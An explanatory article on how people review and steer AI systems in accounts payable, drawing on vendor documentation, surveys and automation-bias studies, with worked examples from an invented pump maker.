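# Human oversight of AI in accounts payable: reviewing, steering and accountability

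## How a company pays its bills, and what AI now does in that work

Accounts payable is the function in a company that receives, checks, records and pays suppliers' invoices. For a long time, clerks opened the post, typed figures into a ledger, chased managers for signatures and made out the payments. AI systems now do some of this work in perhaps one company in five. In those companies, staff spend more of their time checking the software's output or setting the rules it runs under, which is what human oversight means in this setting. Oversight matters because the process ends in payment, and a company that has paid the wrong party may struggle to get its money back.

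The examples use an invented company that makes pumps and receives 10,000 invoices a month, or 500 a day over 20 working days. One of those invoices, from a supplier of rubber seals, is for 120 seals at $45 each, a total of $5,400.

### The path of one invoice

An invoice has to be entered into the accounting system before anyone can do anything with it. In this step, called capture, a clerk records the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date and the amounts. A typing error can turn $5,400 into $54,000, and a supplier who sends the same invoice by post and by email may be paid twice. Companies have long used two checks against such errors. The system rejects an invoice number that it already holds for that supplier, although a stray hyphen is enough to let a duplicate through. Someone also counts the invoices and adds up their amounts before they are entered. Infor's *Options for invoice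 release and approval*, a setup guide for an accounting package, describes a check of this kind, in which the number of invoices in a batch and their amounts have to agree with a control total.

Coding an invoice means assigning each line to an account in the general ledger, the company's master record of what it owns, owes, earns and spends. If a clerk codes seals for the assembly line as office supplies instead of production materials, the supplier still receives the right amount. Coding errors like this go uncorrected because nobody outside the company complains. They still distort the accounts, most seriously when someone records a machine that will last ten years as an expense of the current month. Default accounts for each supplier prevent some of these errors, and a monthly comparison of spending with the budget reveals others.

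The next step is the three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. The pump maker ordered 120 seals at $45, so the invoice agrees with the order. But the warehouse has recorded only 100 seals, so the supplier is asking for $900 more than the company owes so far. The invoice becomes an exception, an item that fails a rule or a match and goes to a person. The match is this step's control against overcharging and bills for goods that never came. It doesn't cover bills that arrive without a purchase order or delivery note, as those for rent, electricity and lawyers' fees often do, and it depends on an accurate warehouse count.

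At the approval step, a manager who knows the purchase decides whether the company should pay the invoice at all. The manager can make a mistake by approving payment for something nobody wanted, or by signing without looking. Companies set approval limits by amount, so that larger sums need approval from more senior people. At the pump maker, a team leader may approve up to $5,000, a department head up to $50,000, and the finance director anything above that. The seals invoice goes to the department head. A team leader could avoid this by asking the supplier to split the bill into two invoices of $2,700, so auditors look for such pairs.

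Payment release is the final authorisation that sends money from the company's bank account. Somebody first gathers the invoices that are due into a batch, which may at this point include a wrong bank account, a repeated payment or a late alteration. Traditionally, a second person must approve the batch. Oracle's *Approving Payment Batches* describes a procedure in which the software does not submit a batch for processing until an approver accepts it. Oracle's *Approving, Rejecting, or Editing Payment Batches* adds that only designated approvers may act on a waiting batch, which then goes to a next-level approver if the company has named one.

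Posting means making an entry in the ledger. Accountants post an invoice as a debt once the company has accepted it, and post the payment once the money has gone. An entry can be in the wrong month or for the wrong amount. Companies usually find these errors through reconciliation, in which someone compares the ledger with the bank statement and the suppliers' statements.

Segregation of duties, a principle that applies to all these steps, means dividing a transaction among people so that no one can both make and conceal an error or a fraud. If one clerk could add a supplier to the supplier master file (the company's record of its suppliers and their bank accounts), enter an invoice from that supplier, approve it and release the payment, he could pay himself and the records would look regular. If different people do these tasks, he needs an accomplice. Honest mistakes also become easier to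 spot, because a colleague with no stake in the earlier step looks at the result. The principle does not stop two people who collude, and a department of three has trouble applying it at all.

### From fixed rules to AI agents

Much of this process was automated before anyone used AI. A three-way match compares numbers, which ordinary software does well. The newer AI systems work differently, which affects how people can control them.

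The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a private-sector initiative of five associations of accountants, finance executives and auditors. Its 2013 *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* sets out what a company needs in place to meet its objectives reliably. COSO's February guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026), applies the framework's five components and 17 principles to eight kinds of work that generative AI does, including matching supplier invoices to purchase orders. It lists risks, controls and measures for each.

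Emett distinguishes generative AI from robotic process automation, in which a software bot follows if-then rules to imitate a person's clicks and keystrokes. The bot does not learn or adapt. If a supplier moves the total to another corner of the page, the bot stops or copies whatever is now in the old place. Generative AI can cope with the new layout because it works from probabilities, but for the same reason it can be "confidently wrong". Emett therefore advises companies to treat its outputs as claims that need validation.

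An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a task by using other software, with limited human input. One example is the Payables Agent in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and business management software. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, the agent's sequence of actions is not hard-coded. The underlying model chooses each step based on general instructions in plain language and the captions and tooltips on the screen. If the accounting program rejects an entry, the agent can read the error message and try a different entry. A company can test a fixed rule on a handful of cases and rely on it until somebody rewrites it, but tests of an agent become less reliable over time because it may handle a difficult invoice differently from one month to the next.

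The research firm Forrester sees agents moving accounts payable towards what it calls supervised autonomy, but it cautions that products branded "agentic" are far more common than products with real autonomy.

### What current products do

Software companies supply most of the descriptions of these products, and they write to sell, so the functions are better documented than the results.

AI has gone furthest in capture, which Forrester reports already runs without people in many organisations. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox and extracts text and amounts from PDF attachments. It looks for the supplier by tax registration number and by name and address, and if those fail, it uses AI to search past transactions. The agent handles up to 100 emails a day. The pump maker's 500 daily invoices would be five times that limit if each arrived in a separate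 email. BILL, whose payment software serves nearly 500,000 businesses, claims about 99% accuracy on common invoice fields in *AI in financial operations built to automate (almost) everything*, based on the most common fifth of its bills.

AI systems that code invoices commonly attach a confidence score to each suggestion. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a post whose author works with the software company PredictAP, explains that the company's product scores the supplier, the property and the ledger account separately and sends an invoice to a person where the model's confidence is lowest. PredictAP retrains its models daily, using accountants' corrections as training material. The author thinks the pace of learning is difficult to get right, because a system that learns too fast picks up the accountant's mistakes, while one that learns too slowly makes her correct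 the same error repeatedly.

AI is newer to matching, because rules already handled the easy cases. Forrester describes agents that handle partial deliveries and service contracts, propose solutions based on how staff settled earlier cases, and escalate only the ambiguous ones. For the seals, such an agent might propose paying for 100 now and holding the remaining $900 until the other 20 arrive. Zip, a purchasing software company, advertises an agent that holds a problem invoice, gives the right person a specific task, and releases the invoice once that person resolves the problem. Microsoft's preview documentation listed purchase order matching as a future feature of its agent, but *Automate the Gaps*, by Microsoft partner Stoneridge Software, now describes the agent as supporting the three-way match.

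Software companies disagree about whether AI should make approval decisions. The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals* reports on an agent that compares each bill with the supplier's history and shows the approver any unusual change in amount, frequency, coding or currency. The agent cannot approve, reject or change a bill. ApprovalMax set that limit before development began, and its customers had asked that no record ever show the AI as the approver. By contrast, Coupa (2026), which sells software for managing company spending, has a new agent that automates approve-or-reject decisions by comparing an invoice's attachment with the invoice record.

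Coupa claims that in its first five weeks in production, its Payment Batch Creation Agent autonomously ran 14 payment batches, with 2,395 payments totalling $20.1 million. The agent assembles the batches but does not pay them. As PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* points out, a person or a separate system has to approve the release before the money moves. Coupa's wording leaves open how many customers the figures cover, though Bacudo (2026), in *Coupa launches largest AI release for procurement teams*, took them to describe one. Coupa did not say how many payments were wrong or how many batches an approver sent back. The average batch held about 171 payments worth $1.4 million in total, which is a lot for one approval to cover.

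Vendors also differ on whether a person must approve an invoice before the software posts it. Microsoft says its agent only produces drafts and never posts an invoice without a person's approval. It also treats creating a new supplier as a high-risk action that needs a person's approval. Tungsten Automation sends what it calls clean invoices straight to the accounting system and brings the exceptions to people.

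Some products let the customer decide how much the AI does on its own. In October, Tipalti (2026) announced an agent that covers the whole process from capture to reconciliation, with a setting for which activities it handles independently and which require human approval. Tipalti expects users to hand over more as their confidence grows. In the same month, BILL introduced a central page where a finance team can see what the AI has done, switch individual tools on or off, and control how much the AI does. BILL's own research suggests why it thought customers would want this. In that research, 86% of the leaders of small and medium-sized businesses reported using AI tools in their financial operations, and 19% trusted AI completely. Both companies let the customer decide what would justify more confidence.

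### How many companies use it

Estimates of how many companies use AI in accounts payable depend a good deal on who runs the survey. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 183 chief financial officers and senior finance leaders in May and June 2025. Of these, 59% used AI somewhere in finance, and 37% of those users applied it to accounts payable, or about 22% of the whole sample. This is the most independent figure available, though it is more than a year old. The Institute of Financial Operations & Leadership (IFOL, 2026), a professional body, published its survey with the software company SAP Concur. The survey found that 19% of organisations used AI in accounts payable and another 30% planned to within twelve months. Among the users, 58% applied it to invoice capture, 49% to matching and approvals, and 40% to detecting duplicates or fraud.

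Other surveys report much higher adoption. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI in Accounts Payable Experiences Uptick* reported a 72% figure from the software company Vic.ai, which counted AI use anywhere in finance, including accounts payable. Ardent Partners' *The State of AP 2026 Pt. 5* (2026), part of a study sponsored by two software companies, gives 58%, but that includes the 34% of its 194 respondents who were piloting AI. Only 23% had deployed it across several functions. With Ardent's pilots excluded, three surveys put adoption at about one in five.

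Even that may overstate how deeply companies use AI. About 77% of IFOL's organisations still enter invoices by hand, and Gartner says elsewhere that only 4% of finance teams have moved AI beyond pilots. This 4% is hard to reconcile with Ardent's 23%; the respondents probably mean different things by deployment. In a survey for the software company Basware (2026), 61% of 200 finance leaders said their organisations had rolled out AI agents largely as an experiment, and one in four admitted they did not fully understand what an agent looks like in practice.

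### Reviewing and steering

People oversee these systems by reviewing and by steering. Reviewing means checking the AI's individual results before or after they take effect. At the pump maker, a clerk sees in the draft of the seals invoice that the software has coded it to office supplies, and she changes the account to production materials. Steering means directing the AI through rules, limits, instructions, corrections and interruptions that govern many items at once. When the clerk mentions the seals to her manager, he adds an instruction to code everything from this supplier to production materials. That instruction applies to every later invoice from the supplier, including the occasional one for gloves, which will now be coded to production materials too.

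Most teams both review and steer the AI, sometimes without noticing. Tipalti says its agent applies users' corrections to future invoices, so a clerk who corrects one invoice also steers how the agent handles later ones, even if she thinks she is only reviewing.

Reviewing and steering also depend on each other. In an example from Emett, a company configures an agent to post a reconciliation by itself only when its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception arises. Everything else goes to a queue for human review. Setting the threshold is steering, and working through the queue is reviewing. Suppose that the pump maker sets a threshold that lets 7,000 of its 10,000 monthly invoices through. The staff then review 3,000 a month, or 150 a day. If someone takes a minute to lower the threshold so that another 1,000 pass, the staff review only 100 a day, and no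 person checks those additional 1,000 invoices each month.

Emett therefore wants several people to approve any change to the threshold, and a sample of postings to be checked afterwards to confirm that accuracy has not fallen. The guidance also applies segregation of duties to the AI, so that whoever can configure its settings does not also approve or review its outputs. At the pump maker, the manager who sets the threshold should not also clear the queue, which may be awkward in a small team where only one person understands the settings.

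## What people catch and miss when they check AI's work

A review protects a company only from the errors the reviewer notices. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that a reviewer detects. Suppose the pump maker's AI gets 200 of the 10,000 monthly invoices (2%) wrong and, for simplicity, that staff check all 10,000. With a catch rate of 90%, they find 180 of the wrong invoices and miss 20.

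The number of errors that get past review is the number of invoices multiplied by the AI's error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers miss. For example, if an AI processes 10,000 invoices with a 2% error rate and reviewers miss 10% of the errors, 20 errors get through. Software companies advertise the AI's error rate, or its accuracy, which sounds better. The share of errors that reviewers catch is harder to know because missed errors aren't recorded, so a company has to plant known errors to measure it.

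The catch rate also differs from the reviewer's accuracy. A clerk who approved all 10,000 invoices without opening one would be right 98% of the time, but her catch rate would be zero.

### Why reviewers let errors through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search software for security flaws, summarises the two kinds of error this bias produces. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag.

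The seals invoice can illustrate both. Suppose the AI codes the seals to office supplies. If the account field had been empty, the clerk would have thought about what the seals were for and chosen production materials. Instead, she sees a plausible account already filled in. She checks that the supplier's name and the total match the PDF, then follows the AI's incorrect advice and approves the draft.

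Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice twice, the second time with a hyphen in the number, and the duplicate check misses it. The clerk knows that duplicates normally bring up a warning, so when she sees none, she doesn't search for an earlier invoice. Every field on her screen is correct, so she could check each one carefully and still pay the supplier twice. Omissions like this are harder to prevent because the reviewer sees nothing to disagree with.

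The idea comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied both errors in simulated cockpits with automated aids. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, the tendency to adopt it without independent verification. They attributed both to how people allocate their attention. On that account, a clerk with a long queue and a month-end deadline will check least where the software seems to be working well.

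A reviewer may also miss errors because they are rare. If a clerk checks 150 invoices in an eight-hour day and 2% are wrong, she encounters three errors, or one every two hours and forty minutes. Her attention may drift in between, and it could drift just as much if a colleague had entered the invoices. Fatigue is a separate problem that builds up over a shift and lifts after a rest, whereas automation bias can affect how she checks even the first invoice of the morning.

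These causes are hard to tell apart because each results in someone approving a wrong invoice. It is also unclear how much automation contributes. In a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that accuracy was significantly worse when the advice was inaccurate, whatever the label. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be a readiness to accept any answer already provided.

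### Checking an agent's work

Reviewers have more to check in an agent's work than in a filled-in field, because an agent takes many steps and any of them can go wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people verifying the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

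In the first study, participants set the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

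In the one failed attempt at ordering a pizza, the agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held two. The participant believed the log. An accounts payable agent's log could mislead a reviewer in the same way. An entry stating that the agent compared an invoice with the goods received is the agent's own account of its work. To check whether the quantities agree, the reviewer has to open the warehouse record.

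The researchers then tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done, and asked participants to judge whether its finished answers were correct. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design had its own set of questions, which may explain some of the difference.

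The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the seals example, an agent might report that it found the supplier, opened the purchase order, compared the quantities and proposed a payment. Those are the right steps in the right order, but the clerk can't tell from them whether the agent read the delivery quantity correctly.

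For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface that linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot and log entry. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary display, and half the answers were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary display. The researchers found no meaningful effect on accuracy, but participants found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

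They also became more confident, most of all when they were wrong. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements caused this. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent's log recorded a requirement as met, even if the log was wrong.

Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the ordinary display. A company that tested such an interface by counting right decisions would record an improvement, even though just as many errors were getting through.

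With so few participants, none of these estimates is precise. The effects on accuracy and speed could be zero, and the increase in confidence in wrong answers could be anywhere from almost zero to very large.

The participants were also checking things like museum prices, which may matter because this was not their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the result and earned more by finishing quickly. An accounts payable clerk has more reason to check carefully, because they will have to take the supplier's call if something is wrong.

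Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating beside each one (*Source-Dependent Deference* also describes this experiment). The researchers made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

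### What accountants do with uncertain suggestions

The evidence closest to accounts payable comes from bookkeeping. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used one company's AI-based accounting software. Only about 10% of the surveyed accountants used AI daily, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

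*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's summary that quotes the paper at length, reports large productivity differences between accountants who used AI and those who did not. AI users supported 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, and spent more on quality assurance and talking to clients.

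Choi and Xie also report better financial records, with firms using 12% more accounts to categorise transactions. Using more accounts makes reports more detailed, but it doesn't show that each transaction is in the right account. An invoice for seals could move from a vague category to a precise but wrong one and still raise the count.

The software in the study attaches a confidence score to its suggestions. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, writes that senior accountants stepped in when the confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to take the output at face value, even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers' finding that less experienced accountants may also use the AI's suggestions too little.

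More experienced accountants also used the AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which are entries for costs a company has incurred but not yet recorded from a bill. MIT Sloan quotes Choi and Xie's concern that accountants still tend to follow the AI when it suggests diverging categories for uncertain transactions.

If the pump maker gives the queue of low-confidence invoices to its newest clerk, flagging them may make little difference. Even a clerk who reads confidence scores well gets no help from them when the AI is confident and wrong, because that invoice looks like the ones it got right.

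In their registration of *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), Choi and Xie acknowledge that the accounting firms chose to use AI, which limits what the study can show about cause. Firms that adopt new software early may already be better organised or have simpler clients, and either would account for some of the 55% difference. The comparison between senior and junior staff has a similar weakness, because experience was not randomly assigned and seniors may handle different work. MIT Sloan presents seniors' better reading of confidence scores only as a possible explanation for their larger gains.

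To address self-selection, Choi and Xie planned an experiment that would randomly assign AI assistance to some accountants and not others. In a pilot, the assisted participants categorised transactions faster and more accurately. This is better evidence of a benefit than the field data, but it doesn't show what share of the AI's errors people catch. They can become more accurate overall by accepting mostly correct suggestions while missing many of the wrong ones.

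### Rejecting correct results

Reviewers can also reject correct results. With 2% of the pump maker's invoices wrong, 9,800 are right. If the staff wrongly reject 1% of those, they create 98 unnecessary problems a month and catch 180 real errors, so about one objection in three is mistaken. If the AI's error rate halves and nothing else changes, they catch 90 errors and wrongly reject 99 correct results, so just over half of their objections are mistaken. The 1% is invented, but the same pattern appears whenever errors are rare.

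Some mistaken rejections only cause a delay, but others put a new error into the books, such as when a clerk moves correctly coded seals to office supplies.

Recent experiments with auditors deal more with this error than with automation bias. Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes experiments in which auditors received advice from a specialist who had relied heavily on AI. Auditors who were first asked to reflect on their weakest skills, which often included digital ones, were more likely to discount the advice. They also judged the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same in every condition. When auditors reflected on their strongest skills first, the discounting disappeared, and in a second experiment such auditors gave the advice more weight than a neutral group did. The researchers interpret the discounting as self-protection. If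 they are right, telling clerks that AI will make their skills obsolete could make them worse at reviewing its work.

A system's explanations also affect how people treat its output. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) compared auditors' reliance on human specialists and on automated systems. With less specific explanations, the auditors thought less deeply about the evidence and made judgements that suggest an aversion to algorithms. *On Humans and AI* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues, 2026) studied a financial reporting dilemma and found that people followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation. They seemed to discount advice without one, and sometimes reacted against it.

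Having an AI explain every suggestion may not help people catch its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted wrong answers because the explanation sounded reasonable, so explanations can make people more accepting of both good and bad results. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A clerk can easily check "Coded to production materials because the purchase order names the assembly line" by opening the order. "Coded on the basis of similar past invoices" sounds just as helpful, but she can't quickly confirm it.

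False alarms also commonly lead people to stop using a system's output. If the software flags dozens of correct invoices a day as possible duplicates, clerks learn to dismiss the warning even when it's correct. Too many approval requests can also make clerks less attentive.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026), which proposes a procedure for dividing accounting work between people and AI, warns that a checkpoint meant to correct excessive deference to AI (automation bias) could also encourage people to reject sound advice. The procedure asks accountants to record their own estimate before seeing the AI's. Huang, Xiao and Wang acknowledge that accountants may then cling to an initial mistake, and have not yet tested whether the procedure improves their judgment. The pump maker should count mistaken rejections as well as missed errors, because a clerk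 can catch every error by rejecting everything.

### When the AI improves

Suppose the pump maker's AI improves and gets only 1% of invoices wrong, or 100 a month. The staff notice that it is nearly always right and check less closely, so their catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. They now miss 50 errors a month, more than twice as many as before, even though the AI makes half as many.

The fall to 50% is an assumption. The company would be worse off only if the catch rate dropped below 80%. At that rate, reviewers would miss 20 of 100 errors, the same number they miss when they catch 90% of 200. Whether the company ends up worse off therefore depends on how much reviewers relax when the software improves.

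*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, offers a reason to expect reviewers to check less as AI becomes more accurate. In its model, a reviewer gains from a correct decision, but checking takes effort, so she checks only when she doubts the AI's answer enough to justify it. More accurate AI leaves her with less doubt, so she checks fewer cases. Checking always gives the right answer in the model, so no errors get through with a useless AI, because she checks everything, or with a perfect one, because there are none to find. Errors get through when the AI's accuracy is somewhere in between.

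Suppose a check at the pump maker costs 60 cents of a clerk's time, finds every error, and prevents a $50 loss whenever the invoice is wrong. At an error rate of 2%, a check saves $1 on average, which is more than it costs, but at 1% it saves only 50 cents, which is less. Checking less can therefore be a sensible response to better software for the average invoice, but a poor one for an invoice where an error could cost $50,000.

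Dell'Acqua tested the idea on recruiters in an older experiment. He hired 181 professionals to review 44 job applications each and select candidates solely on mathematical ability, and he checked their choices against test data. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with an AI that was always right, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time, or to work without AI. They knew how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the recruiters could earn a bonus for accuracy.

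Recruiters did better with any of the AIs than with none, and best with the perfect one. But those with the 75% accurate AI outperformed those with the 85% accurate AI. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to follow the recommendation. The difference in performance was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. The experiment doesn't justify buying less accurate software, and it supports the claim that better AI reduces effort more strongly than the claim that it leads to worse decisions.

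Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters did better than their less experienced colleagues with the 75%-accurate AI, but worse with the 85%-accurate and perfect ones. They were more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helped only when the advice was poor. Choi and Xie's senior accountants seem to have been more selective, perhaps because they could use a score on each suggestion to decide where to look, while Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew only how accurate their AI was overall.

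The experiment also provides limited evidence about fatigue. Recruiters spent less time per application in the second half of the scored task, but their accuracy hardly changed. They may have tired or become quicker at the task. The whole job lasted about an hour, so the experiment can't show how a clerk performs at the end of a full day.

AI may also reduce people's interest in the work itself. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who use generative AI to automate tasks will feel less intrinsic motivation and therefore judge less well. They have designed two experiments to test this. If they are right, paying clerks a bonus for catching errors might not fully restore the catch rate.

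A catch rate of 50% is believable. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants caught 54% of wrong answers, and Dratsch's most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 45.5% of the cases with wrong advice. The 90% at the start of the example looks generous by comparison. The evidence for a fall of 40 points is much weaker. The radiologists did worse because a particular suggestion was wrong, so their results don't show what they would do with a more reliable AI. Dell'Acqua did vary the AI's reliability, but the resulting difference in right and wrong decisions was too small to rule out chance.

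If the pump maker's staff caught 54% all along, they would miss 92 errors a month with the old AI and 46 with the new one. After the switch, they would miss more errors than before only if their catch rate fell below 8%. A team that reviews well has more to lose from relaxing its checks than a team that was already missing half the errors.

All these reviewers faced far more errors than an invoice clerk does. The AI was wrong in 15% or 25% of the recruiters' cases, 30% of the radiologists' and half of those in the last agent study, compared with 1% or 2% at the pump maker. Clerks could do worse than the experiments suggest if rare errors make them less attentive, but they could also do better because they can compare most of what the AI enters with a document on the same screen.

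## Deciding which steps AI may complete without a person

Reviewers miss errors and their time costs money, so a company has to choose which of the AI's results to send them. A simple rule compares what a review saves with what it costs. Review is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the item is wrong, d is the catch rate, L is the loss if the error passes and c is the cost of a review. The left side is the average loss that one review prevents.

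### Working the rule

Suppose the pump maker's reviewers catch 60% of errors (d = 0.6) and each review costs $4, or five minutes of a clerk's time at $48 an hour. Both figures are plausible. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants caught 54% of wrong answers, and *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) put the cost of a person's review of a legal invoice at $4.17 to $4.47.

A routine $500 invoice from a regular supplier has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $50. Reviewing it costs $4 and saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $50, or $0.30. A $60,000 invoice from a new supplier has a 3% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $20,000. Reviewing that one saves an average of $360, or 90 times the cost of the review.

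The rule follows from a result in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), which presents a theoretical framework for judging software that reads financial documents and contains no test results. The framework compares the expected loss from accepting an item unchecked, pL, with the cost of a review plus the expected loss from errors that the review misses. If reviewers leave a share p(1 − d) of items wrong, review is better when c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to the rule above.

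With d and c fixed, the pump maker can simplify the test and review any invoice for which p × L exceeds $6.67. The seals invoice has $900 at stake. If the chance of an error is 2%, p × L is $18 and a clerk should review it. The catch rate is the least certain of the four numbers because it varies with the reviewer, the display and the reliability of the software. Halving it to 0.3 doubles the cut-off to $13.33 but changes none of these three decisions.

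Staff time also limits how many items people can review. At five minutes each, 150 reviews a day take twelve and a half hours. A clerk who has to do them all in one working day gets about three minutes for each and will probably catch fewer errors. Lonkar therefore caps the share of items sent to review at what a company's reviewers can handle.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each invoice separately, but AI errors often repeat. Suppose the software has a 1% chance of misreading a supplier's new layout, and the supplier sends 40 invoices a month. A reviewer who catches the first error prevents 40 losses of $50, or $2,000 in all. That raises the gain from reviewing the first invoice from 30 cents to $12, so it makes sense to check the first few invoices after any change, even when the amounts are small.

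Errors can also accumulate. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes AccountingBench, an early test in which AI models kept a real software company's books for a year. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Those models are old, and newer ones may stay accurate for longer, but an uncorrected error still carries into the next month's balance.

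The rule also fails for fraud, but for a different reason: a fraudster can choose the invoice amount to avoid review. If staff know that invoices under $500 skip review, a dishonest employee can submit fakes for $490, and p for small invoices is no longer 1%. A confidence score doesn't help much, since the AI may have read the fake invoice perfectly. Sending a random share of small invoices to a person makes the exemption harder to exploit.

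Some checks are compulsory regardless of the calculation. A company must screen its suppliers against sanctions lists even when a match is unlikely. Tax rules, contracts and the company's own approval policy may require other checks, so the finance team should identify all the compulsory checks first and apply the rule only to the rest.

The size of L depends on whether the company can reverse an error and on who would notice it later. An accountant can move the cost of seals from one account to another with a single entry. A supplier will complain about being underpaid but may keep quiet about being overpaid. The company may never recover money sent to a stranger's account. Suppose the pump maker overpays the seals supplier by $900, and a later comparison with the supplier's statement would recover the money two times in three. The expected loss is then $300, p × L falls to $6, and the review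 is no longer quite worth its cost.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

A confidence threshold is the score above which the system processes an item without human review. The score is useful only if it matches how often items are actually correct, a property called calibration. To check calibration, the company takes invoices whose correct values it already knows, groups their fields by score and counts the errors in each group. Among fields with a score of 95%, about 5% should be wrong. If 12% are wrong, the company should treat that score as 88%. It should then test the threshold on a fresh set of invoices, because a threshold picked to suit one set will look better on that set than on the next.

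A confidence score can be right on average but misleading for particular groups of invoices. Northeastern University's post explains that "90% confident" means the prediction would be correct in nine out of ten comparable cases, but that nobody has defined which invoices are comparable. Suppose 1,000 invoices have a score of 90% and, as expected, 100 of the predictions are wrong. Regular suppliers might account for 800 of the invoices and 24 of the errors, and new suppliers for the other 200 invoices and 76 errors. A single threshold would treat both groups alike, even though the error rate is 3% for regular suppliers and 38% for new ones.

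AI models' ratings of their own confidence are often a poor guide to whether their work is correct. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC had two models read invoices and advertising order forms and rate their confidence in each field. Given one correct and one incorrect field, the correct one had the higher rating only 54% to 74% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers used these ratings to set thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted fields at or below 10%, at most 7% of fields passed.

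Asking a model the same question five times was no better, because a model that misreads a character often misreads it the same way each time. A score that combined four factors worked: how legible the text was, whether the value sat where that field usually appears, whether the amounts added up and whether a second model agreed. With it, 49% to 72% of fields passed at the same target. A 10% error rate would still be far too high for most payments. By the pump maker's test, it is acceptable only where an error costs less than about $67.

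In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) reports a similar improvement with GPT-4o, an older model that got about 26% of the sampled invoice fields wrong. Among fields in the top band of a combined score, 99.1% were right. The test set had only 267 fields, so that figure probably reflects one mistake in about 110. Kumar works for Perfios, a software company.

Small tests leave a lot of doubt even when they find no errors. Lonkar shows that after n independent checks without an error, a company can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is about 1% after 300 clean invoices, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. An error rate above one in 3,000 is enough to justify reviewing the $60,000 invoice. To rule out a rate that high, the pump maker would need about 9,000 clean checks of similar invoices, and it may never receive that many. Invoices from one supplier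 also share a layout, so they provide less evidence than the same number from different suppliers.

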